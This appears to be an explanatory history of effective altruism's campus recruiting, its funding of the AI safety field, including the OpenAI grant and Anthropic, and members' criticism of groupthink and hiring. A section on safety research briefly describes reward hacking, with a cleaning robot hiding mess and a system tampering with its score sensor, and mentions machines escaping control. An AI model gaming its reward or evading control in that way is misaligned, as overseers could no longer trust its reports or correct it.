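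Groups gave away books by members, such as MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, and invited people to join an introductory course, which they called a fellowship. In *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021), a Stanford organiser advised others to advertise aggressively and to talk about careers, because students responded much better to talk of careers than of donating. Some groups kept the course small. Yale's took 16 of 80 applicants in the summer of 2020, because its organisers had found that a smaller course left only the most excited people.

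The course lasted eight to ten weeks, with reading and a discussion each week. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee (2023), a former president of the Columbia University group, caricatured its version. In his account, the first week was about how much good a person can do, the second compared charities and the third encouraged empathy with animals. The fourth was about the end of the world, the fifth about longtermism and the sixth about AI. In the seventh week participants discussed their own views, and in the last their facilitator told them about conferences and retreats.

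Organisers also met promising students one to one. Stanford's organisers recommended this over general events, along with group chats, shared housing and optional daily meals together. Many of the Stanford group's core members counted one another among their best friends. They enjoyed the work more, and did more of it, because it meant spending time with friends.

Retreats took students away for a weekend or longer, often to a rented house. One organiser who taught the introductory material at a retreat spent about $9,000 on eight students, or $1,125 each. An ordinary course cost about $1,800 for 12 to 14 students, or around $140 each, including books, meals and a few socials. The retreat gave students many more hours with committed members, with no classes to attend.

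The next step was an EA Global conference, where people spent much of their time in one-to-one meetings. Banerjee had been involved for just three months when the movement flew him to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat. He had about thirty one-to-one meetings at the conference and became president of his group shortly after returning home.

Students could then get careers advice from 80,000 Hours, take an internship or look for a job at an EA organisation. The Stanford team helped run a summer research programme on existential risk for 70 people. Other students became recruiters. Buck Shlegeris, who helped manage a fund for this work, thought most suitable students at the right universities should spend the equivalent of at least one full-time year of their degree organising a group.

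### What the groups produced

Quarterly estimates in *CEA Groups Q4 '21 & Q1 '22 update* (Rothman and Gledhill, 2022) add up to about 1,500 people starting the introductory course in person during 2021 and another 850 online.

CEA put the course completion rate at about 81% in early 2021. A later figure for the online courses was 67%, counting anyone who attended seven of the eight sessions. When CEA also required people to write up any session they had missed, the rate fell to between 20% and 55%. In the online introductory course, 40–50% of participants scored at least nine out of ten on a final multiple-choice test.

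Recruiters cared most about the number of "highly engaged EAs". *A model for engagement growth in universities* defines them roughly as people who put most of their energy into the causes EA favours.

Stanford's organiser gave the fullest account of how one group produced dedicated members. When the organiser, a master's student, took over in mid-2019, the group had one real organiser and a weekly discussion that few people attended. With a grant from CEA, the student spent about 40 hours a week on the group. By mid-2021 the team had run CEA's first worldwide online courses, which introduced more than 500 people to EA. About ten people, at Stanford or reached through its programmes, had gone from knowing little about the movement to being "super dedicated" to a career in it, and at least five who were already dedicated had become better informed and better connected.

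Ten out of 500 would be 2%, but that isn't a conversion rate, because most of the online participants had no connection with Stanford's own group. The organiser's time gives a better idea of the cost. If the ten came from one year's work:

40 hours × 50 weeks = 2,000 hours

2,000 hours ÷ 10 people = 200 hours per person

Even if only one of the ten changed direction because of the group, a year of organising would have redirected a working life of about 80,000 hours. The total time spent was higher, since other organisers also contributed, though some of the 2,000 hours went on conferences and internships. The calculation also assumes that the new careers do more good than the old ones.

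Stanford was exceptional, and CEA wanted to know whether beginners could do the same. In autumn 2021 it gave seven new groups mentors, a stipend for organisers and a ready-made plan for the term, and 105 students completed the course. Thirty groups took part the following spring. By autumn 2022 there were 63, in 21 countries, with about 112 organisers, of whom 104 took a stipend. Joris, McCurdy and McKinnon (2023), in *Retrospective*, reported what happened in these 63 groups:

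- Almost 4,000 people attended an event in the past year.
- Almost 700 completed the introductory course in 2022.
- About 250 went to an EA conference in 2022.
- Organisers of 27 groups counted 55 to 66 people who had become highly engaged that term.

A new group produced about two highly engaged members in a term, while CEA thought its top campuses produced eight to ten a year. CEA suspected that organisers were counting generously. Its own "very, very rough guess" was that 15 to 25 people had become highly engaged because these groups existed. CEA had spent 0.9 of a full-time employee's year on the groups, plus the stipends and the mentors' time. By the values CEA had put on a recruit, even this number of people was worth well more than it had spent.

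CEA was "quite skeptical" of the measure, however. Organisers interpreted it differently, and it showed nothing about a group's atmosphere, what its members did, or whether new recruits had thought hard about the arguments.

### Restaurant dinners and free flights

In 2013 about a dozen people worked for CEA in a poorly lit basement below an Oxford estate agent. They ate baguettes and hummus every day, and salaries started at £15,000. By early 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune was estimated at $24 billion, had joined Moskovitz and Tuna as a donor. MacAskill reckoned that the movement could spend about $2 billion a year without drawing on its capital.

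CEA's support for student groups grew quickly. In the second quarter of 2021 it paid for 16 small projects by local groups, covering expenses such as food, books and events. In the first quarter of 2022 it paid for 75, and it was answering applications within three days.

In *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, Rosenfeld (2022) expressed concerns about spending that many members shared. He remembered meetings where people shared a discomfort about eating in fancy restaurants, because the money could have gone to charity. By 2022, groups were paying for weekly restaurant dinners to attract people. He thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile, but he was hearing more objections to it than to the movement's ideas. Some committed members asked whether sending privileged students to an Airbnb for the weekend could really be the best use of money.

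Rosenfeld worried more about how the money affected people's judgment. He imagined a first-year student who reads a free copy of *Doing Good Better* and learns that they can get a salary and flights around the world by starting a longtermist group. He asked how much time that student would spend looking for flaws in longtermism. He had met several organisers who weren't convinced of longtermism but were drawn to it by the money. He had also heard people talk, perhaps jokingly, about pretending to be effective altruists for a free trip.

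He suggested booking cheaper hotels, publishing the reasoning behind large expenses and telling people plainly that a grant did not require them to agree with the funder. He also wanted members to remember that every $5,000 or so spent on a speculative project could have saved a life; at that rate, the $9,000 spent on the retreat for eight students could have saved nearly two.

Several people replied that frugality had put off recruits too. One had taken the movement's early reluctance to spend as a sign that members weren't serious about their ideals. Another, who hired people for an EA organisation, said that more candidates asked why the salary was so low than why it was so high. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours observed that frugality had been a hard-to-fake signal of altruism. He wasn't sorry to lose it, because it also led to guilt and burnout, but he thought the movement needed something to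 replace it.

MacAskill replied at length in May, calling for "judicious ambition". He missed the basement, but thought members should now do whatever had the most impact, even if frugality felt more appropriate. He feared both that the movement would waste its money and that it would do too little with it. He considered recruiting an excellent investment. By his estimate, the movement had raised more than $30 billion for about $200 million, a return of 150 to 1. Much of that $30 billion was Bankman-Fried's fortune, which vanished in November. MacAskill believed the return was very good even without it.

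He agreed that luxury looked bad, especially on campuses, and said that most of the worst errors were avoidable. He also accepted Rosenfeld's deeper worry that people might come to believe whatever got them funded, but guessed that deference to people with a reputation for being smart was a bigger problem. He hoped that having more funders would help people with unorthodox ideas. More funders might help a researcher, but they do little for the student in Rosenfeld's example if they all want longtermist groups.

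### The students who walked away

Two days after MacAskill's post, *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (Hawking, 2022) described some people the groups had failed to recruit. One friend of Hawking's attended the introductory course and offered criticism when the organisers invited it. They thanked him, didn't really answer, and spent the following weeks building on the claims he had disputed. Another friend freely called the movement a cult but had never been to an event, as far as Hawking knew. Hawking had read a lot about EA before university, but kept away from the local group because it seemed to be trying too hard.

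Hawking objected to organisers who introduced EA by reading from a script, and to those who kept notes on students, without asking permission, in the kind of database salespeople use. One organiser admitted that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play them. Some group organisers had known about effective altruism for less than a year.

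Hawking argued that these methods selected the wrong people. In an invented example, a student called Alice has met many persuasive ideologues and wants to test the assumptions before going further, while another, Bob, is unsure what to do with his life and would like somebody to tell him. An organiser whose success depends on the number of highly engaged members will find Bob much more rewarding. If every group favours people like Bob, they slowly fill the movement, and some become organisers and recruit more. Yet the movement's leaders had said they were short of managers, experts on government and people who could work out what matters most, and had ranked all of these above technical experts on AI.

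The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it was a handful of Hawking's friends. One reader pointed out that it would be just as easy to invent a sceptic who loved the movement and an aimless believer who joined a different club. An organiser in Cambridge had slightly more evidence. At a freshers' fair, people at a neighbouring table had overheard about ten groups of three calling EA a cult. That was only 1–2% of the students who passed, though many others may have thought it without saying so in earshot. The organiser had also heard that the free books felt like doctrine, and someone from London said a visitor had compared them to free Bibles. Members in Boston lent their books instead of giving them away.

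Counting recruits could not settle the matter, because the count excluded the people Hawking was worried about. Someone had to ask those who had left, and Hawking suggested offering them pizza in exchange for answers. Hawking also advised organisers to stop any practice that many people would find creepy if they knew about it.

### The pull towards AI

Banerjee had been one of the movement's successes. He wrote his criticism in August 2023, after a year as president at Columbia, and said he felt the movement had duped him. At the retreat in San Francisco, almost everybody had told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He knew too little to argue, so he nodded and sometimes said "that makes sense". He went home calling himself a longtermist. People in the movement approved without asking for his reasons, but when he later began to have doubts, they expected him to justify them.

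He then did much the same to others. In the last week of a course he led, he asked the five participants which problem was most pressing. Two chose global health, two chose AI safety and one chose climate change. The two who chose AI safety had no background in the field. Banerjee encouraged them to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

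A group could drift towards AI without anybody deciding that it should. The course presented several causes, but the organiser put his time into the people who chose AI, and the others concluded that the movement wasn't for them. Banerjee said every highly engaged member he knew had settled on AI safety, except those who arrived already committed to animals or trained in biology. He thought few had compared the causes for themselves.

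The movement as a whole had more varied priorities than Banerjee's circle. In the 2020 EA Survey, 58% of the most engaged respondents and 38% of the least engaged gave top priority to at least one long-term cause, a category that included pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. The gap fits Banerjee's account, but it would also appear if people who already cared about the far future liked the movement more. Banerjee suspected that he was overestimating the influence of facilitators.

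He blamed retreats in particular, saying they disabled people's "epistemic immune system", their normal resistance to bad ideas. Participants heard confident claims for days, had no time to read the counterarguments and didn't want to be the odd one out. His own experience in San Francisco supports this. But by his account, a retreat he ran for new members from four universities convinced none of them to take EA seriously.

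Banerjee thought his pay for running the group was outrageous, because students run other clubs without pay, most EA organisers came from wealthy families, and the money hadn't made him work harder. He proposed paying only those who needed it, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour.

MacAskill was the first to reply, and he largely agreed. He had felt pressure himself to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He pointed out that a local group can easily count new AI safety researchers, but not people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions. His main proposal was to give AI safety its own movement, because otherwise it might "end up eating EA".

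Other readers of *University EA Groups Need Fixing* gave a less sinister reason for the emphasis on AI. A malaria charity can buy bed nets and hire people who have never heard of effective altruism. Work on existential risk needs people who care enough about the problem to figure out what to do themselves, so recruiting is more valuable there. This is a sensible reason for an AI safety organisation to recruit students, but one reader noted that such recruiting could fill the movement with people worried about extinction even if extinction were not the most important cause.

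### What changed

Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's work with universities, told Banerjee that he wasn't alone. She said her team most often turned down groups because their organisers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding the main arguments about them. She defended retreats as a rare chance to think about large questions, but wanted people to have other communities to go back to. CEA had stopped paying stipends by default, so organisers now had to ask for them, and it was considering ending them. McCurdy said the pay had let her give up part-time jobs in college to run her own group.

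CEA had also begun looking for a better measure than the number of highly engaged members. In late 2023 it merged its programme for new groups with the one for established groups to save on overheads.

Fewer students were coming by then. Leong (2024) gathered figures showing that 291 people in the Netherlands completed the introductory course in 2022 and 212 in 2023, as some interest moved to courses on AI safety. Recruiting later picked up in places. In autumn 2024 CEA gave a few groups more intensive help, and according to *Joris P's quick takes*, applications for their courses rose from 14 to 32 per group. Bluhm (2026) reported in *College students you should run a virtual summer EA intro* that by May 2026 more than 130 people had signed up for Princeton's online summer course, which groups were now aiming at students who had not yet started university.

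## How the movement's money and people helped build AI safety, 2015–2022

In 2015, MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and some scattered researchers made up most of the AI safety field. By 2022 there were new research groups, scholarships, a policy centre in Washington and a large AI company, Anthropic, that described safety as its purpose. Donors and staff with links to effective altruism contributed to nearly all of them.

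### Who paid

Open Philanthropy made its first grant for the long-term future in 2015, according to *Historical EA funding data*, a tally compiled in 2022. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* adjusted 107 of its AI grants for inflation and fitted a straight line to the yearly totals for 2015–2021. The line rose by $9.3 million a year, but the totals varied so much that, even with no underlying trend, chance would produce a slope this steep about 11% of the time. Open Philanthropy often paid for several years of work at once, as in 2021, when it gave Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley $11 million to last five years.

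Nobody kept accounts for the whole field, so Open Philanthropy's share can only be estimated roughly. CEA estimated that the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's records to estimate that the movement spent about $40 million in 2019. Ord guessed that total spending in 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million. If these figures are roughly right, the movement paid for most of the field, and Open Philanthropy was the main source of the money. But the estimates count only work on the dangers of advanced AI. Universities did a good deal of research on making ordinary AI systems reliable, and including it would reduce the movement's share considerably.

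Jaan Tallinn, who had supported the Singularity Institute, began giving through his Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019, and two cryptocurrency donors gave MIRI nearly $20 million in 2021. FTX's fund gave about $20 million to AI projects in the first half of 2022. One reader of the 2022 tally calculated that this was ten times what Open Philanthropy had given to AI that year. But the compiler replied that the downloadable database showed only one label per grant, and that one AI grant of more than $13 million was listed under "Longtermism". In 2026 the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* still described Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, as the biggest funder in the field by far.

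### The OpenAI grant

In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory, just over a year old, that worked mostly on making AI more capable. It approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a larger proposal. It would give OpenAI $30 million over three years to use as it saw fit, and would receive no shares. Karnofsky would join the board, where he and one other member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explained that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and much less from what the money paid for.

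Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to any company that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It believed a partnership might make safety research respectable, open up careers for people who wanted to do it, and help Open Philanthropy understand a field it had only recently entered. It also believed that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on safety. Open Philanthropy doubted that anybody could plan ten years ahead, and preferred to be in a position to react.

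When OpenAI launched, it promised to distribute AI as widely as possible, whereas Open Philanthropy thought that companies might need to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and for serious study of future policy problems.

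The page ended by disclosing that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing this, but it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, so people with a stake in the decision may have helped to choose the recipient.

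Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. One year's payment of $10 million exceeded CEA's estimate of worldwide spending on AI safety that year. Hoffman suspected that the money mattered little to OpenAI and that the real benefit was an endorsement from people worried about AI. An account in the EA Forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* partly supports this, describing Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's leaders, as glad to have Open Philanthropy join but untroubled if it declined.

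Open Philanthropy had said it would judge the partnership partly by whether it concretely changed what OpenAI did. An anonymous commenter in the same thread recalled that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. The commenter added that it is hard to say what a board would have done without a particular member. The commenter's account is believable, but the influence it describes is modest for $30 million.

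### Jobs, training and new research groups

Some of the other grants went directly to people. The amounts listed in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a scheme for doctoral students in machine learning, come to about $7.5 million for the classes of 2019 to 2022. The 2022 class cost $1.84 million and supported 11 people over five years:

$1,840,000 ÷ 11 people ÷ 5 years ≈ $33,000 per person per year

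That is far less than a salary at an AI company, so a funder could support many young researchers for the cost of one large grant.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which took donations from Open Philanthropy and individual members, made smaller grants, typically of about $25,000, for people to spend a few months retraining or trying out a research idea. The Stanford initiative that ran a summer programme for students also started the training scheme now called MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* recounts how people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world largely outside universities. They avoided some of academia's faults this way but may also have lost some of its strengths.

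80,000 Hours steered people towards these openings and towards the AI companies. Many members went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could greatly improve human life and could also destroy it, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026).

Karnofsky had refused to recommend MIRI in 2012. Five years later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced $3.75 million for it over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI was getting. Open Philanthropy also supported the Future of Humanity Institute and Russell's centre, and later Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded in 2021.

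On policy, Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* described support for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a Georgetown University think tank), the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and scholarships. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it was hard to know what to aim for, because tighter regulation in America and Europe might prevent a catastrophe or might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Given that uncertainty, it was reasonable to train people who could work on the question later.

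Open Philanthropy discussed the dangers of relying on one funder in a footnote to the OpenAI grant. An organisation that gets most of its money from one source is accountable mainly to that source. The funder must either give it feedback that nobody else balances or leave it accountable to almost no one. OpenAI had plenty of other money, but Open Philanthropy acknowledged that this was less true of its other AI grantees.

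### What counted as safety research

Yudkowsky and Bostrom had described the danger, but a doctoral student needed something to work on. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the paper that turned their worries into a technical agenda was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei, Christiano and four other researchers published in 2016. It set out five problems, and illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

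- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight:** its owner can't check every job, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration:** it should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
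- **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean in an office, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

A researcher could work on any of these without believing in superintelligence. They are also small-scale versions of the dangers people had feared earlier. For example, Karnofsky's imagined game-playing system, which tampers with the sensor that reports its score, is a case of reward hacking.

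The fear of extinction still influenced what people called safety research. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes AI safety's distinctive scenario as a machine that escapes its designers' control, and says that the field's research often includes forecasts of future AI abilities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that defining AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, though simple and appealing, fits badly with how people in the field talk. That definition would include, for example, work on a face-recognition system that leads police to arrest the wrong man. Researchers on such problems usually called their subject AI ethics and mostly worked with one another. In a map of co-authorship across the two fields, about 83% of the links were between people in the same field.

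The movement's method encouraged this split. A funder who ranks problems by importance and neglectedness will pass over harms that other people already study and look for a catastrophe that almost nobody studies. That is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it resulted in a field called "AI safety" that gave little attention to many of the ways AI was already hurting people.

### Anthropic

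Dario and Daniela Amodei, who both held senior posts at OpenAI, left with several colleagues at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. The founders argued that some safety research is possible only on the most capable models, so a company that takes the dangers seriously should build such models itself. Open Philanthropy had made a similar argument for developing a close relationship with OpenAI, but Anthropic's founders would run their own company.

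Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested. That was about three times what 80,000 Hours estimated the whole movement had spent on AI safety in 2019. FTX put in about $500 million the following year. Unlike the OpenAI grant, these were investments, so the people who believed most strongly that AI was dangerous would also profit if Anthropic succeeded.

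Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that Time magazine found deep ties to EA among Anthropic's early staff and funders, and that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. Dario had advised the movement's largest funder and Daniela had married the man who ran that funder, but a person can have such connections, and hire many members, without accepting the movement's moral views. People in the movement helped to fund and staff Anthropic, but the evidence does not establish that Anthropic is an EA organisation.

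### Two critical studies

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed kept seeing the same close-knit group at AI events. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that when Bankman-Fried's money arrived in 2022, she expected it to spread their ideas much further. Some computer science professors used FTX grants to take a term off teaching and didn't ask what the donor hoped to achieve.

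Ahmed and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. They examined four areas in which this community recruited people and developed its ideas: web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, meaning that the researchers observed how the community behaved.

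The study opens with the example of a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence* and follows forum debates about doing the most good. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Community building thus supplies researchers, whose work the community then discusses and teaches. Members also move into companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to shape how others think about AI. The study identifies close networks and shared jargon as sources of influence, but warns that they could lead everybody to think alike.

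The account fits what Stanford's organisers and Banerjee described from the inside. But the researchers chose to study this one community in depth, without parallel groups such as AI ethics. Most academic fields have jargon, friendships and favourite funders, so we can't tell from the study whether AI safety was unusually closed. Ahmed's complaint about secrecy is more specific. She told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts suggesting that people leave out or play down a project's connection to EA. Medical researchers have to declare who funds them, and it is hard to see why AI researchers should be exempt.

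Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres made a much broader criticism in the same journal issue. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's introduction to their paper, summarizes their argument that a family of ideologies leads companies to try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most of what a human mind can. The ideologies' initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind them to the Anglo-American eugenics movement.

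Torres, who spent ten years in these circles and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that profit explains why Google and Microsoft invested billions in AI but not why anyone founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. On this account, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded DeepMind because they had already accepted the idea that superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction. The people racing to build AGI had learned their ideas about it from the same people as those who feared it.

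Torres also objected to the term "existential risk". It covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a future in which people stay much as they are might count as a catastrophe, while one in which enhanced descendants replace them might not. Few people who hear a politician promise to prevent human extinction would expect the promise to allow for that replacement. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the issue, concluded from the paper that engineers should build tools for particular jobs, such as diagnosing a disease, because people can understand and control such tools much more easily.

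In reply, Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questioned whether a label for such a loosely connected group of beliefs is informative. The movement's spending gives some reason to doubt it. About 63% of the $2.6 billion in grants since 2012 recorded in *Historical EA funding data* went to global health, which fits poorly with the pursuit of a post-human utopia. Torres accepted that many people at the AI companies reject the ideas or have never heard of them. The history of how the companies began is the strongest part of the critique, because it concerns what particular founders read and believed. The link to eugenics does less to discredit present work on safety, because people can take up a question from thinkers whose views they reject, and a machine that ignores its operators is dangerous whatever its designers think about human enhancement.

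### Would the field have grown anyway?

AI safety would probably have grown somewhat without the movement. Musk, who did not come from its student groups, paid for most of the first research grants in 2015, and Russell lent the subject his academic reputation. Companies also have commercial reasons to want AI that does what customers ask. By one rough estimate, four AI companies were spending about $32 million a year on their safety teams by 2023, compared with Open Philanthropy's $46 million.

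But the companies' spending was connected to the movement. Anthropic accounted for the largest part of the $32 million, and members of the movement had taken safety jobs at the other companies. Karnofsky had found that the danger had no academic field of its own, so somebody had to pay the first people who studied it, before there were any products to fix.

AI ethics grew over the same period with little help from EA, so research on the harms of AI could attract people and money without the movement. AI ethics research was mostly about discrimination, privacy and the power of large companies, and very little of it was about machines escaping human control. The movement therefore probably had its biggest effect on what researchers studied, and brought work on loss of control forward by some years. Much of the more practical work, such as stopping a system from exploiting flaws in its reward,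 would have come anyway once companies had products that misbehaved.

### Did the movement speed up the race?

Karnofsky later agreed with part of this criticism. He told an interviewer that, all else being equal, faster progress in AI is bad because it leaves less time to prepare, and that some people thought OpenAI had harmed the world by speeding it up.

It is less clear that the grant sped up OpenAI. The anonymous commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* called it a misunderstanding to think that OpenAI might not have existed without Open Philanthropy. OpenAI was already over a year old, and its backers had promised $1 billion. But OpenAI has since put the total donations to its nonprofit at about $130 million, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million would be nearly a quarter. The grant must therefore have mattered more than the promises suggest, though it would have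 made little difference after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

The endorsement may have mattered for longer. Open Philanthropy hoped that association with a leading laboratory would make safety research respectable, but it could also reassure worried young researchers that OpenAI was a good place to work. If they then helped make the models more capable, the partnership sped up the work it was meant to make safer. Nobody has measured how often this happened.

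The case is stronger for Anthropic, because people close to the movement supplied much of its early capital and staff. Anthropic's defenders can reply that its founders were already building advanced models at OpenAI, so they brought little new talent into the race, and that they might do more for safety in their own company. But they created another well-funded competitor, and a company has less reason to delay a release for more testing when a rival is catching up. Whether Anthropic reduced the danger overall depends on whether its research and example help more than the extra competition hurts. The donors who backed it bet that they would, and showed much the same confidence in their own judgment that Karnofsky had criticised at the Singularity Institute in 2012.

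## Criticism of groupthink, deference and status

The people who built up AI safety had to answer questions that no experiment could settle, such as how likely a catastrophe was and whether another AI company would reduce the risk. Members of the effective altruism movement relied heavily on one another's opinions about such questions. From 2013, a series of critics, most of them members themselves, argued that this reliance had made the movement's shared beliefs much less trustworthy than they looked.

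### Pretending to actually try

Ben Kuhn ran an effective altruist student group at Harvard. In *A critique of effective altruism*, Kuhn (2013) tried to write the strongest case he could against his own beliefs.

Kuhn distinguished between pretending to try to improve the world and actually trying. Someone who pretends takes the first plausible idea. Kuhn himself had once planned to help humanity by writing software to check mathematical proofs, which drew on his two best skills, programming and higher mathematics. Someone who actually tries compares the options and picks the one that does the most good. Kuhn thought members had noticed this difference and assumed that noticing it was enough. In his view, they ruled out whatever other members would obviously object to, then chose what they liked from the remaining options. He called this "pretending to actually try". A would-be poet, for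 example, might ask the movement's Facebook group for the best utilitarian arguments for becoming one.

Kuhn expected growth to make things worse. A larger movement attracts more people who join because of social pressure, and since they didn't base their beliefs on evidence, new evidence is slow to change them. He called the result "epistemic inertia". Most members were also white, upper-middle-class and comfortable with analytic philosophy, mathematics or computing, so they were likely to overlook the same things.

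Kuhn offered no data. He thought members gave to global health mainly because GiveWell could measure it, and that reducing existential risk might be better value. Over the following decade many of the most committed members turned to existential risk, which counts somewhat against his complaint because it shows that members could change their minds. Later critics asked whether thousands of people had weighed the arguments themselves or had followed a few who had.

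A commenter called Vaniver complained that Kuhn had merely asked effective altruists to be more like effective altruists. Kuhn's remedy was more self-awareness, which introspective people are happy to admit they need. Vaniver suggested the harder exercise of imagining that in ten years you regard your work for the movement as a huge waste of time, and explaining why. Kuhn later added a note conceding that he hadn't quite written the case against EA he had intended.

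### The jobs everyone wanted

Kuhn had worried that members chose careers to suit themselves, but by 2019 others worried that too many members wanted the same few jobs.

*The career and the community* (2019) traced this to unwritten recommendations. When people accused 80,000 Hours of misleading them, its staff often pointed to pages that already gave the right advice. But members also learned from one another which careers were admirable, and that could easily outweigh a paragraph on a website. To show what the movement might lose, the essay gave the hypothetical example of a country ready for a political campaign on EA's causes, where everyone who would have gone into politics has changed career and nobody is left to run the campaign or even notice the opportunity.

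In *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, published in February 2019, an applicant writing under a pseudonym described how much time they had spent on unsuccessful applications. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. In a year they applied for 20 positions, withdrew from three and received no offers. The hours they listed add up to 298, or about seven and a half working weeks, and employers paid for some of that time in only four cases. Applying to a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute took 50 hours, and applying to be MacAskill's chief of staff took 32, including a two-day trial.

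The applicant had heard that the movement badly needed talented people to work on the long-term future. After 20 applications, it seemed to them that the movement had meant capable people, "Not you," though they acknowledged that nobody had said this.

Another member, who had been more successful, replied that in 2018 they had spent about 101 hours on applications and received three offers, including a place on the same research programme. But they had flown from Germany to San Francisco for a conference and careers advice, which took between 10% and 50% of their available savings.

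Two people's diaries can't show how hard these jobs were to get. CEA published better evidence on the EA Forum, covering 12 vacancies between January 2021 and April 2022. Each attracted about 54 applications. Five were invitations to register interest in possible future jobs, and none of those led to a hire. For the seven jobs that CEA was actively trying to fill, the sum is:

7 hires ÷ (7 jobs × 54 applications) ≈ 1.9%

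CEA compared one of the seven jobs, a product manager's, with similar jobs at technology companies. CEA had hired one of 52 applicants, or 2%, while the companies hired about 4%. It concluded that it might be slightly more selective. A reader objected that CEA should have compared offers instead of hires. All seven people CEA offered jobs to had accepted, while about half the people offered jobs by the technology companies turned them down. The companies had therefore made offers to 8% or 9% of applicants, more than four times CEA's rate.

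CEA's staff replied that the number of applicants depends on advertising. A later product manager job, listed on outside job boards, drew 113 applications. This is a fair objection to the percentages, but advertising doesn't explain why all seven people offered jobs accepted. If each had been as likely to refuse as to accept, the chance of all seven accepting would have been 1 in 128. Seven is a small number, and CEA's long selection process may have deterred less keen candidates, but the figures suggest that people wanted these jobs unusually badly.

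Some members applied for few jobs outside EA organisations. In *My mistakes on the path to impact*, Denise Melchin described ending up on a less promising path than she had once expected. According to an illustrated summary of her post, after her degree and a summer internship she applied for only about seven jobs, all at EA organisations, and took almost three years to start a "real job". She was rejected for five of the seven. Another applicant recalled imagining that a job at a major EA organisation would mean "I have made it now".

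People who believe a job is their best chance of helping anyone can easily take rejection as a judgment on their worth. In *The Cost of Rejection*, Daystar Eld drew on more than two years as a therapist to rationalists and effective altruists, and found that "concern with impact" was widespread and deep among his clients, whatever they had come to talk about. People who see a therapist are not a representative sample of members, so this doesn't show how common the distress was.

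The complaint about EA hiring has persisted. *On failing to get EA jobs*, from April 2024, proposed that employers start with short tasks, because if only 10% of applicants will reach the second round, a test of several hours wastes the time of the other 90%. The writer didn't attribute their own failures to bad hiring practices. In September 2025, *Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for* urged readers to gain experience elsewhere and try again in five years. It described someone who had found nothing on 80,000 Hours' job listings and had since become a director of research.

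### Hiring people who agree

In 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had known the movement since 2015, argued that EA organisations were looking for agreement as well as ability in job applicants, which an employer can do when 50 people apply for a job. She argued that in the long run this would stop the organisations from noticing their mistakes.

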